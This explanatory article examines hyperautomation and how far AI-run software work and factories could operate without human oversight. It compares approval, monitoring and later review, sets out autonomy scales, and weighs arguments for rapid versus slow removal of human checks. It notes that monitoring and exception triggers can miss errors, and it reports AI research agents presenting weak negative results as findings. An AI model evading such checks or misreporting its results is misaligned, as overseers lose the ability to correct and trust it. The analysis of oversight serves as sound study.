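# Hyperautomation: how far AI-run software work and factories could operate without human oversight

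## What it means to run operations without human oversight

Hyperautomation is the attempt to automate every process in an organization that can be automated, by combining artificial intelligence (AI), software robots and machines. In an office, software might read incoming invoices, match them to orders and pay them. In a factory, machine tools might cut parts overnight with nobody on the floor. In a software company, AI might write, test and release a program from a written description. People disagree about how far such operations could go with nobody able to check or stop them, partly because they use one word for several things.

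### The word and what it covers

The term "hyperautomation" comes from Gartner, which sells technology forecasts and advice to companies. On October 21, 2019, the firm ranked hyperautomation first among its ten strategic technology trends for 2020 (Gartner, 2019). It defined the term as a combination of machine learning, packaged software and automation tools used to deliver work. The definition also included the work of finding a process worth automating, analysing and designing it, then measuring and reassessing the result. TechTarget's *hyperautomation* describes the ultimate goal as a process for "automating enterprise automation".

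A year later Gartner (2020) described a disciplined approach to automating "as many approved business and IT processes as possible". "Approved" implies that somebody decides which processes to automate. IBM, which sells automation products, omits that qualifier in *What is hyperautomation?* and describes "automating everything in an organization that can be automated", so that processes run without human intervention.

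Ordinary automation takes over a single repetitive task. The office version that preceded hyperautomation is robotic process automation, in which a program copies a clerk's clicks and keystrokes according to fixed rules. It might open an email, copy the number in the top right corner and paste it into the ledger. Because the rules are fixed, it fails if a supplier moves the number. Gartner said in 2019 that these software robots started the trend but do not amount to hyperautomation by themselves. In an example from IBM, the company Equinix combined AI with text recognition to extract data from suppliers' invoices. Its finance staff now handle only the extractions in which the system has low confidence and the exceptions (cases it cannot handle). IBM, citing Gartner, puts the saving at more than 14,000 hours a year, though both firms have an interest in the trend.

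Niedzielski, Buła and Yang (2024) write in *Hyperautomation as a vital optimization tool in organizations* that hyperautomation needs at least two digital technologies that interact. By this definition, a firm whose software robots and AI system are not connected has only automation. The end state they envisage is a "push-button organization", which performs all its tasks by itself once someone starts it.

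Loukides (2022), in *What Is Hyperautomation?*, noted weak search interest in the term and allowed that it might be a mere buzzword, but he considered the automation of business systems with AI an important trend. Gartner has since moved on to the term "autonomous business", which it defines as a strategy that increases the autonomy of both people and machines (Gartner, 2026). That is a much vaguer idea than running without staff.

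### Agents and controllers

The technology has also changed since 2019, chiefly through the AI agent, an AI model that uses tools in a series of steps to reach a goal. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) requires a software agent to plan and act on its own, so its definition excludes AI that only completes a programmer's lines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, also distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their actions, which directly affect the systems they connect to.

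Factories have used programmed industrial controllers for decades. A controller reads its sensors, runs through logic that an engineer wrote in advance, sets the valves and motors, and repeats the cycle many times a second. The same readings in the same state produce the same output. If a reading falls outside what the engineer foresaw, the controller stops and sounds an alarm or, in a badly designed system, carries on regardless. An AI agent instead starts from a goal, and its model picks each step based on the result of the previous one, without a prewritten sequence. The agent can therefore handle situations that nobody foresaw, but it may also take unexpected actions.

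An engineer can test a conventional controller's logic before installing it and expect that logic to stay the same, but an agent has to be checked partly by what it does. The two can also work together. For example, an agent might choose an oven's target temperature while a conventional controller blocks any value above the safe limit.

### An empty floor and a full control room

News reports about factories "without humans" tend to conflate three things that can change independently: whether people are physically present, what share of the tasks machines do, and whether anyone can check and stop the system.

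A lights-out factory, or dark factory, produces with no workers on the floor, but it can still be under full human oversight. In a hypothetical steel gear plant, nobody is on the floor from ten at night until six in the morning. Robots load the blanks, machine tools cut them and cameras measure the result. Two operators in a control room four kilometres away have video from every line and readings from every machine, and they can change the schedule, override a setting or immediately stop any line. They cannot clear a jam by hand from there, but they can halt the line and send someone.

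The share of work that machines do is separate from whether people oversee them from a control room, and it depends on how one counts. Suppose the work consists of forty tasks and machines do thirty-eight of them, or 95%. Before automation, all forty took 400 hours of labour a week, and the two that people still do, clearing jams and repairing the clamps, took 100 of those hours. Measured in labour, machines have taken over 75% of the work.

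If the two operators go home and the machines keep doing the same tasks on the same empty floor, no one can intervene for eight hours, meaning no one can correct, redirect or stop the system while it works. This is unattended operation, in which a process runs for a stated period with no person approving or watching its actions. There may still be some oversight if the day shift measures the gears in the morning and can scrap a bad batch. There is none only when nobody checks afterwards either, or when nobody who checks could understand or change what they found.

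Software work has no factory floor, and people usually confuse the share of tasks that AI does with the amount of human oversight. If a company reports that AI writes 90% of its code, that figure is a share of tasks. It doesn't measure how much of the code engineers read, which could be all of it or none.

Surveys of executives add to the ambiguity. Gartner surveyed 469 chief executives and other senior leaders in 2025, and eight in ten expected autonomous business to become the dominant form of business by 2030. Gartner (2026) also reported from the same survey that 27% expected their own organizations to operate primarily without human intervention. The second figure is more relevant here, but it doesn't show whether those respondents expected people to monitor the operations.

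### Approval, monitoring and later review

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, stop or correct what an automated system does. These abilities belong together because someone who can stop a system but cannot follow what it is doing has little basis for deciding when to stop it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues against treating a "human in the loop" as a safeguard that is either present or absent. A person may approve a plan, confirm a payment, watch a stream of actions or investigate an accident, and each role comes with different information and a different workload. Most arrangements are built from three forms of oversight.

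With approval, the system halts before an action and waits for a person to permit it. In principle, nothing irreversible happens without consent. However, the work goes no faster than the person reviewing it, and that person's attention declines over time. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes approval fatigue, in which every request feels the same regardless of what it would permit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a long record of approvals is weak evidence of oversight. Some of the delay is avoidable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that need the held action's output, letting independent steps continue, and re-evaluating the suspended steps before they run.

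With monitoring, the system acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in. This works if the person notices trouble in time and the action is slow enough to interrupt. A machine tool may take minutes to cut a gear, but a software agent can delete a database before anyone has read the log entry.

Later review, in which a person inspects the results afterwards, requires the least attention. It suits work that someone can undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists actions that often can't be undone, including sending emails to outsiders, moving money and releasing code to live systems. It argues that later review alone is insufficient where the irreversible effects of these actions would leave an unacceptable risk. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes an agent consulting its user only after an irreversible act as "notification rather than control".

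Firms often mix these approaches. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes a common pattern in which the agent runs alone until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data or low confidence, then stops and waits for a person. Engineers call this management by exception. It saves a great deal of attention, but somebody has to choose the warning signs beforehand, and a mistake that triggers none of them goes unnoticed.

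People also do much of the oversight before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them from the researchers' own company, and found that they set limits in advance and planned jointly with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing its output. The sample is small and consists of heavy users, so it shows that these practices exist but is weak evidence of how common they are. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that constant intervention destroys the autonomy that made the agent worth deploying, while periodic audits are too coarse to prevent harms whose pattern becomes visible only afterwards. Both problems are reasons to expect more oversight in advance. Limits set in advance are valuable, but if nobody revisits them, they are closer to a controller's program than to oversight.

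### Two scales of automation

Engineers began grading the division of labour between people and machines long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Their main addition was to split a job into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

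The ten levels apply most naturally to the decision. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it presents all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 8 it reports only on request, at level 9 only if its own program calls for a report, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person entirely. From level 7 up, the computer needs no one's consent, and the person depends on monitoring or later review, which get harder at each higher level.

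Two tasks illustrate the model. In one, an AI agent fixes a rounding error in a payroll program, and a developer reads the change before release. In the other, the invented gear plant replaces a worn cutting tool at night.

| Stage | Repairing the payroll error | Replacing the cutting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent reads the error report and the code | Sensors record the cutting force |
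| Analysing it | The agent traces the fault to one calculation | A controller compares the force with a wear limit |
| Deciding | The agent proposes a repair and a developer approves it (level 5) | The controller orders the replacement and then reports it (level 7) |
| Acting | Release software installs the repair | A robot arm swaps the tool |

The plant's few lines of fixed logic are far simpler than the agent, but they rank at level 7 rather than level 5 because the plant's engineers have handed over the decision and the developer has not. If the payroll firm released every repair that passed its automated tests and told the developer afterwards, the task would move to level 7 without any improvement in the AI.

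Dan Shapiro, chief executive of the company Glowforge, proposed a ladder for AI-written software in January 2026. Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, notes that he borrowed it from the American levels of driving automation. There are really six levels, since the count starts at zero, as Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, points out in summarizing them:

- Level 0: the AI completes lines of code, or a programmer copies snippets from a chatbot.
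- Level 1: the AI writes small, unimportant pieces, and a person reviews all of them.
- Level 2: programmer and AI work as a pair, and the programmer still reviews every line.
- Level 3: the AI writes most of the code, and the developer becomes a full-time reviewer.
- Level 4: the person works on specifications and plans, like a manager, and agents do the rest.
- Level 5: specifications go in and software comes out of a "dark software factory".

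The payroll repair is at level 3. It would reach level 4 if the developer wrote the specification, left, and came back only to see whether the tests passed, as Grafham describes that level in *Five Levels of AI Programming*. At level 5, no person writes or reviews code. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) reports that one company works this way. Shapiro did not design the levels for factories, though he took the image for the top one from a robot-run plant. By analogy, the tool replacement is at about level 4, because engineers set the wear limit and look at the resulting gears, but nobody inspects each swap.

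Shapiro's ladder is based on his impressions of companies, and it is more useful for naming levels than for measuring them. Osmani objects that such ladders conflate how far one agent goes alone with how many agents run at once. Phoenix argues that the level depends on the repository, where a program's code is stored, rather than on the developer or the model. That seems right for the payroll case, where good tests would do more to justify a higher level than a more capable agent would.

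The top level also differs between scales, so a person may be able to stop one system labelled "fully autonomous" but not another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The observer can only read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch. At level 10 of the older scale, there is effectively no such switch.

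### Three views of where this leads

Some people expect unattended operation to spread quickly and widely as AI systems become able to do the work and human attention becomes the slow and expensive part. Sceptics expect organizations to change slowly and keep people in charge, however capable the tools are. The most pessimistic expect competition to remove human oversight without anyone choosing it, as each firm drops a check because its rivals have dropped theirs. The first and third groups can agree on how fast the change will happen but disagree about whether anyone is deciding to make it.

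Much of the disagreement is over questions that evidence can address. These include what it costs a firm to keep a supervisor and what it loses by dismissing one, how much work AI agents finish unaided, whether machine checks can replace human ones, and what people still do in the most automated plants. Other questions are how fast workplaces adopt the tools, how much work they then hand over, and whether laws, liability and failures keep people in charge or bring them back after they have left.

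## The case that unattended operation will spread quickly and widely

Tamay Besiroglu launched the company Mechanize in April 2025 with the aim of "full automation of all work", as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. That October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in *The future of AI is already written* that people will soon drop out of most work. In their view, tools that assist workers are a passing stage, because agents that replace workers outright will be far more useful and so somebody will build them. They think people can hasten the change or wait for others to make it, but can't prevent it. They also welcome it, since they expect great wealth and new medical cures, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

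Others reach similar conclusions by different routes. Put together, their argument has six steps, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| AI systems complete longer tasks each year | Measurement up to 2026, extrapolation after that |
| A given piece of AI work gets much cheaper each year | Measurement on benchmarks, extrapolation to paid work |
| AI systems work around the clock, and a firm can run thousands of copies | Measurement of computing capacity, plus an assumption that the copies will have enough work they can do alone |
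| Firms that take people out of a process outcompete firms that keep them in | Assumption, with historical analogies in support |
| Software goes first, and AI speeds up the building of better AI | Early measurements inside AI companies, extrapolated |
| Physical production follows, as machines build more machines | Models that assume machines can do all the labour |

Barnett and colleagues argue mainly from competition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focuses on AI research, and Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, focuses on physical production. Many of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a research group that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022, but its staff are more cautious than he is. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research and development.

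### Longer tasks at lower prices

AI models are almost certainly still improving. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided.

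Models with high benchmark scores can still fall short on real work. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. Barnett and colleagues accept that limited abilities make AI an assistant for now, but their argument is about the long run. They don't say when that will be, so a disappointing test in any particular year can't count against them.

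Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that this price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI's o3-mini model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

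The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops by 66% a quarter at first, but two years later the decline has slowed to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A firm waiting for a particular task to become cheap should therefore expect most of the saving early.

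Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cited earlier work with annual figures from 3.23-fold on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. All of these are fast declines, but the figure of 13 depends on the choice of tests. Better hardware explains only a small part of the 13-fold fall. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, which leaves a factor of nearly nine for more efficient models, better software and lower margins. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr added that subsidies may explain some of the fall, since AI companies have used investors' money to sell at a loss.

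As AI gets cheaper, firms have more to gain from dropping human review, because the reviewer's time does not get cheaper at the same rate. Suppose an agent's work on a task costs $100 and a person's review of it costs $20. Dropping the review would cut the total cost by a sixth. If the price of the agent's work falls 13-fold, to less than $8, and the review still costs $20, dropping the review would cut the total by almost three quarters.

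This arithmetic assumes that the price of finished work falls as fast as the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Another reader of the article, who signs as Mira, doubted that because open-ended work also requires retries, software around the model, checks and a person who signs off. Mira expected those costs to fall much more slowly. That seems right to me for the cost of checking.

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs, though they think their numbers are reasonably representative. Lower prices also don't guarantee lower bills, because users buy more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there, ranked by use of agents, made only modest use of them at the start of the year but was spending more than $600 a day on them at list prices by mid-August 2026. The whole research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent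 work for every day of human work. Even if nobody there deliberately drops a check, people have more than three hours of agent work to oversee for every hour they work.

### Copies, and AI that builds AI

A second copy of an AI agent needs only a computer to run on, not the years of training a second accountant needs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Jason Li and Lynette Bye, also of Epoch AI, wrote in October 2026 that the current build-out of computing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. They also asked whether there is work for those agents, which the capacity figures cannot show.

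AI research is the work that AI companies most want to automate. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) reported that this system would be able to set its own research questions.

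OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work "under human supervision", and its staff still choose the research priorities and decide whether to release a system. The company also says it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. Its 2028 aim therefore supports the claim about what AI will be able to do, but not the claim that people will stop overseeing it.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR, an evaluation organization that spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI.

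The reason to expect further acceleration is a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that the loop sustains itself if doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, makes the algorithms at least twice as good. If the algorithms become twice as good, the same chips can support twice the effective research effort, and the next round brings another doubling. If they become only 1.5 times as good, the next round brings an improvement of about 1.27 times and the one after that 1.15 times, so the loop dies out. Estimates from past research leave both outcomes possible, though 80,000 Hours sees a good chance that the returns are high enough to sustain the loop.

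Even with high returns, other limits may hold the loop back. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and it names computing power as another limit. Choosing goals may be one of those hard tasks. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says that in a self-driving loop the AI would have to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose the next one, over a long period, without going off course. Zhang quotes him in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a discussion that Patel hosted. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that deciding what people actually want would be the last part of the work left to humans.

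Patel replies with an example from mathematics, where AI systems have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, without showing much ability to pose deep questions of their own. He argues that this kind of problem-solving is even more valuable in AI research, because AI companies care whether a method works and much less about why. His argument is a good reason to expect fast progress on well-defined problems, but a weaker reason to expect that people will no longer need to define them. If Schulman is right, AI research would settle near level 4 of Shapiro's ladder, with people writing the specifications and agents doing the rest.

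### Why a firm would take the person out

Barnett and colleagues explain the commercial pressure with the example of cleaning a room. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a firm that builds a robot to do the whole job can make a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. They argue that the same logic applies to virtually every job and to countries, since any nation that refuses AI will fall far behind.

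Barnett and colleagues think the technologies that societies have refused so far are a poor guide to automation. Many countries restrict nuclear power, which they argue was easy to do because coal, gas and oil do much the same job. No country has allowed human cloning to become established, but they point out that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. They think a better comparison is with technologies that brought large and immediate gains, such as industrial machinery. Britain banned its export in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway.

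Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, rejects this determinism in *Technocalvinism* and argues that societies can still influence which technologies develop first. The historical cases are compatible with his position, since Barnett and colleagues chose them to show that bans fail, and a ban is only one way to shape a technology. For example, airlines everywhere adopted the autopilot but still put two pilots in the cockpit.

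The cleaning example also shows that the advantage of removing oversight depends on its form. If a person has to approve every move each robot makes, a competitor who drops the approvals gains an enormous advantage. But if one dispatcher watches all thousand robots and can stop any of them, a competitor who dismisses the dispatcher saves only a thousandth of a wage per room and loses the ability to step in when something goes wrong. Competition on cost therefore gives firms a strong reason to drop approvals but a much weaker one to drop light monitoring. Barnett and colleagues could answer that supervision is itself a task, and that a machine can in principle perform any task. But even if a firm could save the dispatcher's wage this way, it might not trust a machine to supervise.

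### Robots that build robots

Even people who expect rapid automation generally expect physical work to lag. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. It adds that this gap would create strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks.

Forethought calls what might follow an "industrial explosion", the title of a paper it published in 2025. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do and how, which requires no new robots. The second relies on autonomous replicators, which are robots and factories that can produce more robots and factories without human labour. In the third, atomically precise manufacturing, machines would assemble products at the scale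 of atoms, using technology that nobody has yet built.

The growth comes from machines that build more machines than are needed to replace themselves. In a hypothetical plant, 100 robots together build 10 new ones a month. If the new robots do other work, there are 340 robots after two years. If every new robot helps build more robots, the total grows by 10% a month, doubles in a little over seven months and reaches about 985 after two years. If 2% of the robots also wear out each month, net growth slows to 8%, and the total doubles in nine months and reaches about 630 after two years.

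The doubling time is roughly 0.7 divided by the net growth rate. Growth at a fixed rate is already fast, but Forethought counts it as an explosion only if the doubling time shrinks. If a better design let each robot build twice as fast, the net rate in the example would rise to 18% a month and the doubling time would fall to just over four months.

The example leaves out almost everything a robot plant buys, including steel, copper, motors, chips and electricity, as well as its need for sites, permits and customers. Any one of these can limit how fast the number of robots grows. If each robot needs a controller chip from outside and the supply of those chips grows by 30% a year, the stock of robots will eventually double only every 2.6 years, however fast the robots can work.

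Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, tries to include these purchases by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He uses them to estimate how fast all industries could expand together if they put their output into expansion and labour cost nothing. In an interview with Forethought, he estimates that the economy would double roughly once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier and that competition would make it difficult for any country to choose slower growth.

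Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for doubling times of a week, and the limits that natural resources would impose. A year of doubling at that rate would multiply output by about 4.5 quadrillion, so weekly doubling could not last long before reaching those limits.

Binder's estimate is more useful, but it assumes free labour, and whether machines can replace all physical labour is disputed. Machines would have to clear jams, repair one another and build on unfamiliar sites as well as run a production line. In the discussion that Zhang reports, Millidge said the most likely reason for a slow future was that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to carry its abilities over from simulation to the real world. Those who expect an industrial explosion can reply that AI-directed human workers would at first do the work machines could not. But production would then still depend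 on the number of people available, and it could not double every year for long.

If machines crossed the gap, annual doubling would greatly strain human oversight even if no one decided to remove it. After ten years there would be about a thousand times as many machines. The same number of supervisors could no longer watch each one, and would have to rely on samples, alarms and other machines.

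## The case that organizations will change slowly and keep people in charge

A stock of machines can double every year only if firms put the new ones to use that quickly. Sceptics doubt that firms can, because they think the pace depends on how long people take to reorganize their work around a technology. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor, and they expect its economic effects to take decades.

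### Four stages between the laboratory and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor split technological change into four stages and argue that each has its own speed limit.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | Computing costs, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Costly errors in real use, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
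| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | The time people need to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through the economy | Company structures, social norms and laws |

Forecasts of rapid automation mostly concern invention, the first row of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if invention could happen arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still take time.

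They illustrate the limit on innovation with two systems that learned by practice. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved by driving, but their developers could not let them crash a million times to learn, so the process took more than two decades. It still led to taxis with no driver, so the example shows only that safety can delay the removal of a person.

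Adoption lags most in uses where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test because their developers can't easily foresee how they will fail. The software company Epic, for example, built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. AI agents are even harder to test in advance than these prediction tools.

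### Work as the control of machines

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI through monitoring, periodic audits, automatic stops when a reading passes a safety threshold, and access limited to the data and tools that a task requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect approval to become rubber-stamping or the system to lose out to a less safe competitor.

They predict that people will spend a growing share of their work controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. Factories have already gone through a similar change. Most work before the Industrial Revolution was manual labour, whereas factory staff now monitor lines, program robots, manage quality checks, respond to breakdowns and do tasks that need more dexterity than machines have. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares the future office worker to a crane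 operator, who decides where the load goes while the crane lifts it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms will pay to keep AI under control because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Of four companies, Waymo had the best safety record and the most commercial success, while Cruise lost its licence and was about to close, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, and their accidents happened on public roads under regulators who could shut them down. A firm whose AI agent makes invoicing mistakes faces much weaker pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets fail when firms can push the cost of accidents onto others, and they want regulation in those cases.

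### The 2026 restatement

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they restate their view that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how seriously a person takes its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to that transformation. People who expect superintelligence to overcome all obstacles score high on the first measure and low on the second, while those who want technology to fit existing institutions score low on the first and high on the second. They place themselves high on both.

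In medicine, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make trials faster rather than accept the delay. Their forecast of slow change is therefore less fixed than it looks, since organizations will change sooner if reformers like them succeed.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more open to the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they said the field was nowhere close to this. Kapoor and colleagues now want to measure progress towards it regularly. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and his main candidate is AI improving itself in this way. He doubts that even this would put people out of work at once, because better models alone don't change the regulations that prohibit some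 productive uses of AI. The models would also still have to be fitted into old systems, and what a profession knows would still have to be written down.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and its performance on open-ended ones. This is partly because of how companies train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A computer can score a program by running tests, or a proof by checking each step, and can do so millions of times. It can't so easily score a choice of research question or a business plan, because the quality of either may become clear only after months and may still be disputed then.

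In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished research papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

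The agents failed mostly through poor judgment. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and ended with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Their drafts went through dozens of rounds of AI review without an acceptance, but they added caveats instead of changing course. A human supervisor could have redirected either project on the first day.

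Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Repeating one project with a different company's model reproduced nearly all the failures, so a quirk of one system is unlikely to explain them. Stronger models have come out since.

METR found a similar pattern, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, even though performance on checkable tasks was still improving exponentially. But agents evidently can also fail at work that is checkable in principle. Code is supposed to be checkable, yet Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents, which succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, failed three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

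Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics wrongly assume AI is improving slowly at some tasks because it is worse at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest. Work at Epoch AI gives his view some support. One researcher there tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. In a later test on a wider set of Epoch's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, the two best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two tests used different tasks, so their results are only loosely comparable.

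Whether the gap stays at a couple of years or widens matters more than its present size. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected and observed time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon projected from benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own research work. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. This is evidence that the gap is widening, but the comparison covers only a few months and depends on the projection as well as the measured work.

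### Why plants keep people on the floor

Manufacturers have a more practical reason to stop short of full automation. If the gear plant makes one kind of gear all year, its engineers can design one gripper and one clamp, write one program, and leave the line to run through the night. But if the plant makes 400 kinds of gear in batches of 50, somebody has to do a changeover before each batch, which means swapping the clamps, loading the program, cutting and measuring a first gear, and correcting the settings.

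A robot could do the changeover, but engineers would have to design and test its movements for each kind of gear. If that work costs $20,000 per kind and the robot saves $2 of labour per gear, the investment pays off after 10,000 gears. At sales of 500 a year, that would take 20 years, and the customer will probably have changed the design by then.

Maintenance is hard to automate because breakdowns vary so much. A worn bearing, a leaking hose and a chip of metal under a clamp may all produce the same alarm. An experienced mechanic may know that one machine drifts on cold mornings, though no manual mentions it. *AI as Normal Technology* cites Karen Levy's similar observation that truck drivers also inspect the truck, secure the load, make repairs and deal with customers. She expects machines to take over those duties much later than highway driving.

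On this argument, most plants should automate only the steady, repetitive work and leave changeovers and repairs to people. Plants with one uniform product could automate much more. But the argument depends on the cost of engineering, which AI may reduce. If an AI system could program the robot from a drawing for $500, automating production of the gear that sells 500 a year would pay for itself in six months. People would still need to handle unfamiliar repairs, but a mechanic who clears jams may have no authority over what the plant's software does.

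### Software teams that changed within months

The pace of change in software counts against the expectation that organizations will change slowly. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), which covers a retreat the consultancy held in June with the programmer and author Martin Fowler, describes change as continuing at an "astonishing pace" since a similar meeting in February. According to data reported by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer in early 2026, 92% of developers use AI coding tools at least monthly.

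Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, reply that software work consists of deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something people can answer for, and that AI has transformed only the second part. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Deciding and delivering still took human time. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, lists a similar conclusion from the June retreat, that the bottleneck is now verifying code rather than writing it.

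But if most of the new lines reached users, the average release contained about six times as much code as before, so reviewers either read far more per release or read less carefully. Firms also have more reason to automate review when it becomes the bottleneck.

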